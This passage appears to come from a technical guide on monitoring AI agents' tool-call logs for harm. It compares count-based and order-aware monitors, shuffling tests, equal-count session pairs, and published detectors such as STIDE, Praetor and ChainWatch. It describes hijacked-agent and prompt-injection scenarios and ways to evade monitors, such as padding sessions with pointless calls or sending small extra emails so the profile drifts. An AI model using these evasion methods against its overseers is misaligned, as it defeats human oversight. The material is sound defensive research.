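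The more recent *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) tested 672 combinations of data, detector and settings. All the detectors ignore the order of events, so the study doesn't settle how much order matters in system logs, but it does show that a result on one log is a poor guide to results on another. HDFS was the easiest of the seven data sets, with a mean AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.658 for BGL and 0.466 for Spirit, both supercomputer logs. A statistical model explained 37% of the variation in scores when it treated the data set as one factor among several, and 70% when it allowed the effects of the other choices to differ between data sets.

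One of their detectors looks only for terms absent from its training data. With clean training data, it was almost perfect on Liberty, a third supercomputer log. It did badly on the log of a web service, where messages typical of failures also occur in normal runs, but in much smaller numbers. Checking whether those messages appear is not enough on that log, but counting them may be enough.

The comparison also depends on how the builder divides sessions between training and testing. Le and Zhang found that choosing training sequences at random, instead of using the earliest ones, can give a detector information from the future and inflate its accuracy. Nyyssölä and colleagues saw a similar effect in a decision tree trained with labels, where random selection raised mean F1 from 0.79 to 0.96. They saw hardly any effect in detectors trained without labels.

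*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that most HDFS sessions repeat one of a few count patterns. Random selection also makes the test easier, because the same patterns then appear in both the training and test data. If both versions of a detector score close to 1 on these familiar sessions, comparing them will show little about whether order matters. A stricter test for agents would hold out whole tasks or tools.

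Cutting sessions into windows can also hide the effect of order. If an agent reads a confidential file in one window and sends an email in the next, a detector that scores each window separately can't detect which came first. To test precedence rules, a builder should keep each session whole.

### Shuffling the actions

The shuffling check rearranges the actions within each session and keeps the session's label. This preserves the count vector and removes the information in the order. Papers on system logs often use "shuffling" differently, to mean randomly assigning whole sequences to training and test data.

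Shuffling the actions within each test session shows whether an existing detector uses their order. Testing whether order helps the detector detect harm also requires shuffling the training sessions and retraining it.

Suppose a monitor flags any session in which an email follows a confidential read. Each session in the test set has one confidential read and one email. The email comes after the read in the 100 harmful sessions and before it in the 100 harmless ones, so the monitor's AUROC is 1. After random shuffling, the email follows the read in about half the sessions of each kind, and the AUROC falls to about 0.5. A count-based monitor would get the same score before and after shuffling, even though only order distinguishes the harmful sessions from the harmless ones. An unchanged score is therefore not enough to show that order is unimportant in the logs, because the monitor may be ignoring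 it.

A lower score after shuffling can also mislead, because shuffling may put an edit before the search that located the file, or a refund before the purchase. A detector trained on real sessions may do worse on these impossible sequences even if order has nothing to do with harm. Retraining on shuffled sessions avoids this problem, because the detector is then trained and tested on the same kind of sequences.

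Kirtac and Maple (2026), in *ETH-TraceBench*, compared true and shuffled event order using transactions from Ethereum, a public blockchain. Each transaction produces a list of events, and a transformer had to recognize trades in one task and forced sales of a borrower's collateral in another. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Task | True order | Shuffled |
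|---|---|---|
| Trades | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| Forced sales | 0.947 | 0.948 |

The labels may again explain why order gave no advantage in either task. In a check of 400 transactions, all 200 positive examples contained an event characteristic of the task and none of the 200 negative ones did, so a detector could classify them by looking for that event. Kirtac and Maple also found that a high score from totals may not carry over to new protocols. A detector that used summary statistics scored 0.953 on the whole trades test, but 0.794 on trades made through protocols absent from its training data.

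The order of actions carries information in at least some agent logs. *ANT* (2026), a data set of agents' network traffic, tests whether order helps to distinguish the scenarios in which agents worked. The test shuffles the actions within every episode 999 times, which changes their order but not their counts, and recalculates how much information the sequences carry about the scenario. The true order carried more information than chance would explain, with a p-value of 0.005 after correction for multiple tests. But a small p-value doesn't mean that the effect is large, and order that helps to distinguish scenarios may not help to detect harm, because an agent may do two harmless tasks in characteristic orders.

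A builder who finds no effect of order should check that the test could have detected one. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) gives a good example of this check, using models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The test puts earlier trials in 50 random orders and measures how much a model's predictions vary. It covers one experiment in which the order of trials carries no information and another in which each offer depends on the participant's previous answer. A good model should react to shuffling in the second experiment, and the models trained on its data did.

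A builder can create a control by relabeling the logged sessions according to something that depends only on order, such as whether the first search came before the first file read. If the detector can't learn these labels from the actions in their true order, then finding that order doesn't help it detect harm is little evidence that counts are enough.

Smaller changes can show which kind of information a detector relies on. On HDFS, removing one message from a sequence raised the anomaly score of *ContraLog* (2026), a neural detector, more than moving one did. This fits the other evidence that message counts matter more than order on that log. The test would be easy to repeat on an agent's log by deleting an approval from one copy of a session and moving it after the payment in another.

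Shuffling works best on action names alone. If the monitor also reads arguments and results, these may reveal the original order. For example, an email might quote a file the agent had already read. A builder also has to remove timestamps and step numbers before shuffling.

### Building pairs with equal counts

Collisions, detector comparisons and shuffling can reveal only harms recorded in the logs. If no session in the data set breaks an order rule, all three will suggest that counts are enough, but they will not show whether such a violation could happen or how serious it would be.

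The main reason to be careful with results from system logs is that an attacker who knows a monitor uses only counts can try to keep the counts normal, while a machine failure does not adapt to the monitor. HDFS and BGL record mostly machine failures, and Landauer and colleagues conclude that most anomalies in the logs they studied are not directly related to the order of events. ADFA and AWSCTD, two collections of operating-system calls recorded during attacks, are a closer parallel to hijacked agents, and a builder can run the same checks on them. However, they contain only the attacks that somebody chose to record.

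The remaining check is to construct the missing cases. A tester can take a harmless session in which the agent gets an approval and then makes a payment, and create a copy with the payment before the approval, changing nothing else. The two sessions have the same count vector, but only the second breaks the approval rule. A set of such pairs tests whether a monitor can use order when nothing else distinguishes the harmful session from the harmless one.

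Ordinary test sets rarely show whether counts are enough, because harmful and harmless sessions tend to differ in other ways too. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) shows this problem in monitors that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal state. Its 280 cases include 141 in which the model took an unsafe action, 99 in which it met an attack but acted safely, and 40 with no attack. Monitors trained to separate the unsafe cases from all the others seemed to give early warning, but one also raised an alarm in all 99 cases where the model met an attack and acted safely. It had learned to detect exposure to an attack rather than whether the model would go along with it. Training only on cases with an attack recovered some of the intended signal.

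A count-based monitor can make the same kind of mistake. If every harmful session in a test set contains extra searches prompted by a planted instruction, the monitor can score well by counting searches, and counts will seem to be enough to detect the harm itself. The monitor can't use this shortcut to distinguish a pair of sessions with equal counts.

Software can label the pairs if the rule is precise enough, and an automaton would be sufficient for the approval rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a more general method that checks an agent's tool calls against contracts. A contract combines an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. The checker can run during a session or on a complete log afterward, so a builder could use it to confirm that reordering a session changed the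 verdict.

A count-based monitor can also be used to check the pairs. If they are matched correctly, it gives both sessions in a pair the same score, so its AUROC on the whole set must be 0.5. Any other result means that the sessions in some pairs differ in a total that the builder overlooked, such as tokens or running time.

The natural measure of a sequence-aware monitor is the share of pairs in which it gives the harmful session the higher score. With 100 pairs, a monitor that guesses will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so getting 55 right is no evidence that a monitor uses the order of actions, while getting 80 right is strong evidence.

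Making the pairs realistic is harder than matching their counts. If the builder only moves lines in a log, the agent may appear to cite an approval that nobody has given yet, and an LLM monitor could notice the contradiction without knowing the rule. Rerunning the agent in a test environment with the approval delayed produces a more natural session. But the agent may make different calls or write different messages, so the builder has to check that the counts still match and that the new text doesn't reveal the answer.

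Even good pairs don't show how often order will matter in practice. A monitor that fails on all of them may miss almost nothing in a deployment where the payment tool can't run without an approval. If the tool allows payment before approval, the builder can count how many past sessions with both actions have the payment first.

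## Building a monitor from counts

When the checks suggest that counts are enough, or when an operator has kept nothing else, a builder can make a monitor that learns how often each action normally occurs in a session and flags sessions with unusual counts. It needs only examples of ordinary use, which helps because an operator may have recorded few harmful sessions.

### Choosing what to count

The simplest choice is one count per tool. If a rule concerns only some uses of a tool, those uses need their own count, as with the confidential file in the pump session. But if the counts are split too finely, such as one for every file, nearly every session will contain an action that is new to the monitor.

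Dividing each count by the total number of calls makes long and short sessions easier to compare, but it also lets an attacker lower an action's share by padding the session. Twelve emails make up 60% of a session of 20 calls, but only 6% if the attacker makes the agent run 180 pointless searches as well. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar trick against monitors of computer programs, in which attackers pad an attack with calls that have no effect. Padding raises the total number of calls, so the monitor should keep the total as well as the shares.

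Resource totals can reveal activity that the action labels don't show. An agent with command-line access could upload an entire database with one command, which would add one to the count for that action but might add billions of bytes to the total sent. In the pump session, by contrast, a price limit would add only a few bytes to a 2,400-byte email.

These totals overlap with the counts, because an agent that makes more calls usually uses more tokens and time. A monitor that adds up calls, tokens and seconds therefore measures session length three times. Tokens per call and bytes per email overlap less with the counts.

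### Fitting a profile and setting a threshold

A basic profile consists of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each count in past sessions. A new session with count x then gets the score

z = (x − μ) / σ.

Suppose an office agent's sessions average 0.5 emails with a standard deviation of 0.7. A session with twelve emails scores (12 − 0.5) / 0.7 ≈ 16.4, far above a normal session's score. But a session that deletes files before backing them up scores the same as one that backs them up first, because the counts are the same.

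A common rule of thumb flags any z above 3, which here means three or more emails. If the agent sends emails independently at a steady average rate, about one harmless session in 70 will contain that many. Small counts like these don't follow a bell curve, under which the rate would be about one in 740. An operator who assumes a bell curve will therefore get roughly ten times as many false alerts as expected.

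Taking the threshold from real scores is safer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) sets it at the score that only a share α of trusted sessions exceeds, where α is the share of good sessions one is willing to flag. The paper uses α = 10%, which would be far too high for an operator with thousands of sessions a day. It also scores each trusted session against a profile built without that session, because including it would make the session look more normal than a new one.

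With plenty of data, a builder can fit the profile to earlier sessions and set the threshold on later ones. Setting a strict threshold takes many sessions. If a monitor flags none of 500 set-aside harmless sessions, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. In the first section's example, where one session in a thousand is harmful, the rate had to be about 0.09% for half the alerts to be real.

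The builder should set this threshold on the combined score, not on each count separately, because a monitor that checks 20 independent counts and allows 1% false alerts on each will flag about 18% of harmless sessions. Naagarajan and Streif standardize each signal on trusted sessions and add the signals with equal weights. Equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.862 for weights tuned on labeled failures. Their signals were tool errors, the text and the model's internal state rather than counts, but the result suggests that a builder without labels may lose little by using equal weights.

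### Short and long windows

A monitor can count actions over a session, an hour or an account's full day. Shorter windows keep some information about order if the operator stores their counts in sequence. The table shows this for the ten calls of the pump session, using five kinds of action.

| Length of window | Numbers stored | Orderings that fit them | Can they decide the email rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
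| Whole session | 5 | 50,400 | No |
| Five calls | 10 | 3,600 | No |
| Two calls | 25 | 32 | Yes |

Windows of five calls don't help with the email rule, because the agent read the confidential file at step 6 and sent the email at step 10, both in the second window. With windows of two calls, the read is in the third window and the email in the fifth. But the operator then stores 25 numbers to describe ten actions, when a list of ten action names would be shorter and keep the whole order.

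If a session of m calls is cut into windows of w calls, two calls at random positions share a window with probability (w − 1) / (m − 1). For windows of ten in a session of 100, that is about 9%. The probability will often be higher for the pairs that matter, because an agent may well delete a file right after backing it up.

Short windows also create more chances for a false alert. If each harmless session has ten windows, and each window has a 1% chance of triggering a false alert, up to 10% of harmless sessions will have at least one.

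Long windows are better at detecting harm that builds up slowly. Suppose an account runs ten sessions a day, and a hijacked agent sends one extra email in each. Most of these sessions stay below three emails, but the average daily total rises from 5 to about 15. If the sessions vary independently, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 2.2, so the extra emails raise its score by 4.5. A builder may therefore want to count the same action both per session and per day.

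### Bags of system calls

Security researchers developed count-based monitors long before there were AI agents. They applied them to system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. An early example came from Liao and Vemuri, in *Using Text Categorization Techniques for Intrusion Detection*, who treated each running program, or process, as a document and each system call as a word. They gave a call that occurs f times in a process the weight

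w = f / √(Σ f²) × log(N / n).

The sum covers every kind of call in the process. N is the number of processes, and n is the number of times the call occurs across all processes. Dividing by the square root corrects for length, and the logarithm is meant to give rarer calls more weight.

Liao and Vemuri built their profile from 606 processes recorded on four days without attacks. They compared each new process with all 606 by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, averaged the ten highest values, and flagged the process if the average fell below a threshold. Cosine similarity ignores the total number of calls, so a process that made every call a hundred times as often would get the same score.

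The monitor detected all 35 attacks in the test while flagging 23 of 5,285 normal processes, or 0.44%. However, Liao and Vemuri chose the alert threshold using the test results, so an operator who had to choose it in advance might do worse. When no false alerts were allowed, the monitor detected only 10 of the 35 attacks. Neural networks that other researchers trained on sequences from the same source caught 77.3% of intrusions with no false alerts, although that evaluation counted errors by session instead of by process.

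Kang, Fuller and Honavar introduced the name "bag of system calls" in *Learning classifiers for misuse and anomaly detection* (2005). They represented each trace of system calls by its count vector and applied standard machine-learning methods to two public collections, from the University of New Mexico and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These simple methods often detected intrusions better than detectors that look for unfamiliar runs of calls.

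*Intrusion Detection System for Applications using Linux Containers* (Abed, Clancy and Levy, 2016) describes methods including one-class naive Bayes, which estimates how probable a bag of calls would be in normal use, and 2-means clustering, which sorts the bags into two groups. It compares them with STIDE, which stores every short run of calls from normal operation and treats any other run as a mismatch.

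Counts probably have an advantage over STIDE when harmless programs often do familiar things in new orders, because the reordering creates unfamiliar runs but leaves the totals much the same. Counts also capture repetition, which STIDE can miss. For example, an attacker who guesses passwords may repeat a familiar run thousands of times and create hardly any unfamiliar ones.

This advantage does not always hold. In their survey, Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues describe a detector for the Linux part of the ADFA collection that used four quickly computed statistics from each trace, such as its most and least repeated values. It caught 78% of attacks, and its two error rates averaged 21%. A detector based on the structure of call sequences was far more accurate on the same data but took days or weeks to train. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues caution that the experiments may not be directly comparable.

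### Counts inside Linux containers

A Linux container is an isolated environment that typically runs one application. In *Applying Bag of System Calls for Anomalous Behavior Detection* (2016), Abed, Clancy and Levy monitored a container running MySQL, a database program. Their monitor moves a window of ten calls along the trace, one call at a time, and checks whether each window's count vector is in a stored set of vectors from normal use. It raises an alert if more than 500 windows in a stretch of 5,000 calls have vectors outside that set.

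Training used 185,000 calls and produced a database of 10,809 vectors, which would occupy about half a megabyte. The monitor then detected every stretch that contained an attack, with a false-positive rate of 0.58%. Training on 860,000 calls reduced the false-positive rate to zero. These results are good, but they cover only one application and one attack tool, and the attack stretches differed greatly from normal ones, averaging 2,862 mismatches against 16.

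The overlapping windows also let this monitor detect some changes in the order of actions. Suppose it uses windows of two actions and normal sessions go "approve, pay, approve, pay". Every window then contains one approval and one payment. The sequence "approve, approve, pay, pay" would produce two unfamiliar windows, although its totals are the same. But "pay, approve, pay, approve" would produce none, even though the first payment has no approval before it.

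To save memory and time, the monitor groups rare system calls into a single category called "other". This would be a bad idea for agent logs, because it could put a database deletion in the same category as a harmless, rarely used tool.

The researchers' real-time version also detected all the attacks, but with a false-positive rate of about 2%. The number of mismatches depended on how much unusual activity an attack required, which is a poor measure of the damage it could do. An attempt to extract everything about the database caused around 42,000 mismatches, while copying a file of user accounts caused 182. An attack designed to slow the database down averaged 37, hardly more than the average of 33 in a normal stretch.

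### Monitors of AI agents

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to groups of cooperating agents to detect silent failures, which produce no clear error signal. They reduced each session to 16 features covering tokens, delays, the path taken, the prompts and the models used. The numbers of tool calls, steps, distinct steps and agents consistently ranked among the most important features, usually above delays and prompts.

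The detectors compared included XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and needs labeled failures, and SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal sessions. The results below are for an assistant that answers questions about the stock market. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, and the last column applies them to a deployment where 1% of sessions are anomalous.

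| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.4% | 0.73 |
| SVDD | 0.965 | 0.963 | 3.3% | 0.23 |

Three-quarters of SVDD's alerts would be false in such a deployment, even though its accuracy is close to XGBoost's. XGBoost's low false-alert rate is based on a single false alert among about 271 normal test sessions. The true rate could plausibly be 2%, in which case only about a third of its alerts would be real.

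Pathak and colleagues also labeled the sessions in a way that favored counts. They called a session anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. The last criterion can be checked by counting, and it applied to 1,484 of the 2,921 anomalous sessions. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous sessions in the test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. In the missed sessions, the agents had typically taken a short wrong path with no repetition or error, and the totals looked normal. Separate counts for each tool might have caught some of these sessions if the monitor had also been given the tools each question required.

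Counts worked less well when Naagarajan and Streif defined failure by the outcome. Their agent served simulated airline and shop customers, and a session failed if the database ended in the wrong state.

| Total used as the score | AUROC, both tasks | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |

Failing airline sessions had longer transcripts than successful ones, while failing shop sessions had slightly shorter ones. A monitor trained on the airline sessions to flag long transcripts would do worse than guessing in the shop, so each kind of work needs its own profile. Another difficulty was that most failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up before finishing. Naagarajan and Streif could identify an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures.

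A simpler design counts only errors. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withholds an agent's answer after its second failed tool call. The monitor also withholds answers containing a number that appears in no tool result. This second check requires content as well as counts. The monitor takes a median of 7 microseconds per session, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model.

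Withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong ones that reach users, so a useful monitor has to withhold a larger share of the wrong answers than random choice would. Gurram checked this for agents running GPT-4o-mini by running the same tasks a second time without the monitor to see which answers would have been wrong.

| How Gurram scored the answers | Wrong among all answers | Wrong among those withheld |
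|---|---|---|
| Matching words in a description of the task | 56% | 66% |
| Recomputing what the tools should have returned | 70% | 54% |

When answers were scored by word matching, the monitor appeared to do better than chance. It cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, but random withholding would have cut it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which answers to withhold. This advantage disappeared under the more reliable scoring. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks, and 100 of those answers would have been wrong, fewer than the 130 expected by chance. Some of the shortfall may reflect variation between runs, because two identical runs disagreed on about 15% of tasks.

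The error count also depended on the software around the agent. At first, Gurram's agents were not shown a description of the arguments each tool required, so they made many malformed calls. Once they could see it, the error rule applied to only 2.7% of sessions. The rule also did not help detect wrong arguments that the tools accepted. When Gurram replaced a correct argument with a wrong but valid one, such as a different city, the rule withheld 3.2% of answers, compared with 3.5% on the same tasks without the change.

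### False alerts and missed harm

An honest user might ask the office agent to invite twelve colleagues to a meeting. That session scores 16.4 for emails, the same as one in which a hijacked agent sends twelve messages to strangers. Comparing the session only with others by the same user, or for the same task, can reduce these false alarms, but leaves less data for each profile. The alert should at least name the unusual count, so that a reviewer knows to look at the emails.

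Even repeating the same work can raise false alerts. Abed and colleagues found that the same MySQL workload may produce different count vectors each time it runs, and they blamed this for why they could not eliminate false alerts in the real-time version. Agents may be harder to profile, since a language model can choose different tools for the same request.

New tools cause a more abrupt problem. Liao and Vemuri's monitor flags any process that makes a call absent from its training data. That may be reasonable for an operating system, whose calls seldom change, but if an operator added a calendar tool to an agent, the same rule would flag every session that used it. The z-score is undefined for a new tool, because the tool's count in past sessions has a standard deviation of zero. The builder can first run the new tool on test tasks to get a provisional profile, while keeping explicit limits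 on its dangerous uses.

Workloads also change gradually, so the profile needs updating. The real-time container monitor does this by adding new count vectors to its database after every stretch without an alert. An attack too small to trigger an alert can then become part of the normal profile. For example, a hijacked agent that sends two emails per session stays below the office agent's limit of three. If a third of the sessions in the next update are like this, the mean rises to 1.0 and the standard deviation to about 0.9, which moves the limit to four. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues note that builders can use statistical methods that discard outliers, but these sessions would not be outliers. Comparing the updated profile with an older, manually reviewed one would reveal the drift.

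No profile will reveal harm that leaves the totals normal. For example, if an agent adds a price limit to an email the user had asked for, the few extra bytes and tokens would be well within the ordinary variation between emails.

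## Building a monitor that reads sequences

A sequence-aware monitor keeps some memory of earlier actions as it reads the log, so it can detect some harm that leaves a session's totals normal. The simplest monitors store only the last few actions. Others keep a running estimate of what the agent is doing, or store one important action until the session ends.

### Short runs of actions

In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed detecting intrusions from the order of a program's system calls. Their first version recorded which calls followed each call one place later, two places later and so on. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced these pairs with complete runs of ten calls. This is STIDE, the method that Abed and colleagues later compared with bags of system calls. It works as follows:

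1. Record a program's system calls in normal use, without their arguments.
2. Move a window of n calls along the record, one call at a time, and store every distinct run.
3. Move the same window along a new record, and count the runs that are missing from the store.
4. For each unfamiliar run, find the most similar stored run and count the positions in which the two differ. The largest of these numbers, divided by n, is the anomaly score.

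The number of unfamiliar runs tends to grow with the length of the record, while the score in step 4 always lies between 0 and 1.

The value of n determines which changes in order the monitor can detect. Suppose an agent should back up a folder before deleting it, and it lists the files before and after each step.

| | Normal session | Harmful session |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | list, back up, list, delete, list | list, delete, list, back up, list |
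| Counts | 3 lists, 1 backup, 1 deletion | 3 lists, 1 backup, 1 deletion |
| Adjacent pairs | list–back up, back up–list, list–delete, delete–list | The same four pairs, once each |
| Runs of three | list–back up–list, **back up–list–delete**, list–delete–list | list–delete–list, **delete–list–back up**, list–back up–list |

A monitor that stores pairs can't distinguish these sessions any better than one that counts actions. If the monitor stores runs of three instead, "delete, list, back up" matches no stored run. The most similar one is "back up, list, delete", which differs in two of three positions, so the score is 2/3.

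Runs of three are no longer enough if the agent lists the files twice each time, because none of them then contains both the backup and the deletion. In general, if the agent lists the files g times before, between and after the two steps, the monitor needs runs of g + 2. In the pump session, the email came four steps after the confidential read, so the shortest run containing both has five actions.

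Hofmeyr and colleagues tested the method on the Unix programs sendmail (mail), lpr (printing) and wu.ftpd (file transfer). To build a profile of sendmail, they sent 112 test messages through it. This produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but only 1,318 distinct sequences of ten consecutive calls. The 53 kinds of call that appeared could have formed about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ such sequences. Normal behavior used so few of them that an attack could stand out.

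| Attack | Program | Unfamiliar runs | Share of all runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflowing memory with a long error message | sendmail | 248–529 | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| Appending an email to a protected file | sendmail | 92 | 25% | 0.6 |
| Changing a file through a mail address that decodes attachments | sendmail | 7–22 | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| Replacing a file through the print queue | lpr | 242 | 9% | 0.5 |
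| Running commands on a misconfigured server | wu.ftpd | 496 | 38% | 0.7 |

The decoding attack produced the weakest signal, and the monitor missed it with runs shorter than six. Increasing the length beyond six made little difference to the scores. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose ten to leave a margin.

These profiles could not produce false alerts, because the researchers treated everything in their test messages as normal. To measure false alerts in real use, they recorded lpr on 77 machines at MIT for two weeks. A profile built from 700 randomly chosen print jobs raised about one false alert per 100 other jobs, and doubling the number of training jobs roughly halved the rate. But they had set the threshold just low enough to catch the print-queue attack, and catching an attack as faint as the decoding attack would probably require a lower threshold and cause more false alerts.

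When Hofmeyr and colleagues trained on the first 700 jobs instead of a random selection, the remaining 2,066 jobs produced six false alerts. Three of these would still have been useful to an administrator, because they came from a machine that lacked a file lpr needed to reach the printer.

They also recorded lpr at the University of New Mexico, using the same version of the program and operating system. In one comparison, the two stores shared only 141 runs, which made up 40% of New Mexico's store and 29% of MIT's. Both profiles caught the print-queue attack, but an operator who used the other site's profile would probably have received many false alerts.

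### Why longer runs need more data

The builder has to record the runs of actions that occur in normal use before the monitor can recognize them. With five kinds of action, there are 125 possible runs of three and nearly 10 million possible runs of ten. At MIT, the set of recorded runs stopped growing sooner when the runs were shorter.

Harmless but unusual actions also affect more of the runs when runs are longer, because one action appears in up to n overlapping runs of length n. If 1% of an agent's actions are of this kind, and they occur independently, about 3% of runs of three contain at least one, compared with nearly 10% of runs of ten.

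A more elaborate model might make better use of limited data. In 1999, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, compared four approaches:

- a plain list of the runs seen in normal use;
- a version that also treats rare runs as suspicious;
- a program called RIPPER, which learns a small set of rules describing normal runs;
- a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state behind the calls.

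The data came from several programs and included more than 44 million system calls from normal use of sendmail. Warrender and colleagues concluded that methods weaker than hidden Markov models were probably enough for this problem.

That conclusion may not apply to AI agents, because a mail program repeats a limited set of routines, while an office agent's work depends on what people ask for. Hofmeyr and colleagues suggested that their simple method might work because their data were well structured, and that monitoring less structured behavior, such as what human users do, might require probabilities.

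### Automata learned from normal sessions

Some agents follow a fixed routine. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, a firewall for these agents. It sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any call that doesn't fit the agent's normal behavior.

Praetor learns an automaton from sessions known to be harmless. Each state consists of the last tool the agent called and up to three tools before that. Praetor adds a transition from a state for each tool that a harmless session calls next. It then removes states with fewer than three observed continuations, because there is too little data to judge them. In one of Dang's examples, a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. If planted text makes the agent send an email straight after reading the ticket, the automaton has no transition for that call, so Praetor blocks it.

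Each transition also limits the call's arguments. A number must fall within the range seen in training, with a small allowance. Text must be close in meaning to earlier text, except for sensitive arguments such as file paths, which must match an earlier value exactly.

Without the argument checks, this is much like an n-gram monitor. A transition links four remembered tools to the next one, so away from the start of a session Praetor checks runs of five tool names. Dang varied the number of earlier tools in each state:

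| Earlier tools in each state | Length of run checked | Success of attacks that begin with three normal steps | Success of attacks in the main test | Normal tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 15% | Not reported |
| 2 | 4 | 45% | 8.5% | Not reported |
| 3 | 5 | 0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 6 | Not reported | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 7 | Not reported | 2.0% | 7.1% |

Tracking more than three earlier tools hardly improved security but blocked more normal work, because many legitimate states then occurred too rarely in training and were pruned. This is better evidence against using long runs than the 10-gram failure on HDFS, which probably came from a fault in the detector. Training on 5,000 normal sessions instead of 500 reduced the share of normal tasks that failed from 2.0% to 0.2%.

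The main test covered customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration. Dang compared Praetor with Aegis, a firewall that examines each call separately and tracks how often events occur.

| Defense | Success of all attacks | Success of attacks that extract data in several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Aegis | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| Praetor | 2.2% | 0% |

Praetor's advantage comes only partly from order. In customer service, 42% of the multi-step attempts ended with a tool the agent never used in normal sessions, as did 28% in database administration and 15% in operating-system tasks. A monitor could have caught these attempts from counts alone. The others ended with a familiar tool in an unfamiliar place. A monitor of whole-session count vectors might have caught some of those too, but Dang did not test one.

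Praetor did less well with agents whose work varies more. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. Changing an agent's tools also caused problems. After Dang replaced a fifth of an agent's tools, 24% of normal tasks failed. Adding 350 sequences approved by a person brought this down to 3.8%, which was estimated to take almost nine hours of an analyst's time.

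Like STIDE, the automaton can miss repetition. If normal sessions sometimes repeat a ticket search, the automaton may allow a hundred searches in a row. Dang suggests adding a rate limit or a detector of unusual volumes, which would bring back some of the totals the automaton leaves out.

### Hidden Markov models

A run of five actions contains nothing about the sixth action back. A hidden Markov model can carry information further by keeping a probability for each of several hidden states, such as the stages of an attack. The model has a probability a_ij of moving from state i to state j, and a probability b_j(x) of observing action x in state j. After each new action x_t, it updates the probability p_t(j) of being in state j:

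p_t(j) ∝ b_j(x_t) · Σ_i p_{t−1}(i) · a_ij.

The sign ∝ means that the model then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an attack has two stages, gathering data and sending it out. It starts with gathering and has a 0.3 chance of moving to sending after the first action. While gathering, the chance that the next action is a confidential read is 0.8 and the chance that it is an email is 0.2. While sending, these chances are reversed. The same two actions then give very different results:

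| Actions | Weight for gathering | Weight for sending | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential read, email | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Email, confidential read | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.10 |

Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose a larger model of this kind for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Its hidden states are six stages of an attack:

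| Stage | Signs in the log |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Listing the available tools and quickly trying several |
| 2. Trust building | Ordinary calls that involve nothing sensitive |
| 3. Injection | Instructions in a tool's output |
| 4. Escalation | Moving from reading to writing, with more sensitive arguments |
| 5. Lateral movement | Calls across servers, changes to configuration, starting other agents |
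| 6. Exfiltration | Reading data and then sending it out |

ChainWatch would describe each call with 20 numbers. Five give the kind of action, such as reading or writing, and one gives the sensitivity of the arguments. Four describe the flow of data, three describe timing, and seven record signs of manipulation in the tool's output, such as commands addressed to the model. A content-blind monitor could compute the kind of action and the timing, but not the sensitivity of the arguments or most of the signs of manipulation.

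The model would turn these numbers into a sequence of stages, and five rules would check the last ten calls for suspicious patterns. One rule blocks a network call if it carries data from a sensitive read up to five calls earlier. The email in the pump session falls within that range, so the result would depend on whether ChainWatch recognized the company's price limits in the text.

Narayan and colleagues have not built this system. They would set the transition probabilities by hand until they had enough labeled sessions to estimate them. They say that moving forward through the stages should be more likely than moving back, and that jumps of more than two stages should be rare, but they give no numbers. They evaluated the design only by tracing five attacks through it on paper, using illustrative feature values.

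In one of these attacks, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. Narayan and colleagues assign the four calls to stages 1, 2, 4 and 6. The jump from 2 to 4 would trigger a warning, and another rule would block the transfer. But a user who asked an agent to pay a new supplier could produce the same four calls in the same order. The evaluation includes no harmless sessions, so it doesn't measure false alerts. None of the six stages represents ordinary work, so the model would have to label every call in a harmless session as part of an attack, probably as trust building.

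The tracing also contains a mistake. In an attack that redirects a victim's WhatsApp messages, only the rule for large jumps between stages fires. Narayan and colleagues report a critical alert, but in their design that rule triggers only a warning.

### Precedence rules for tool calls

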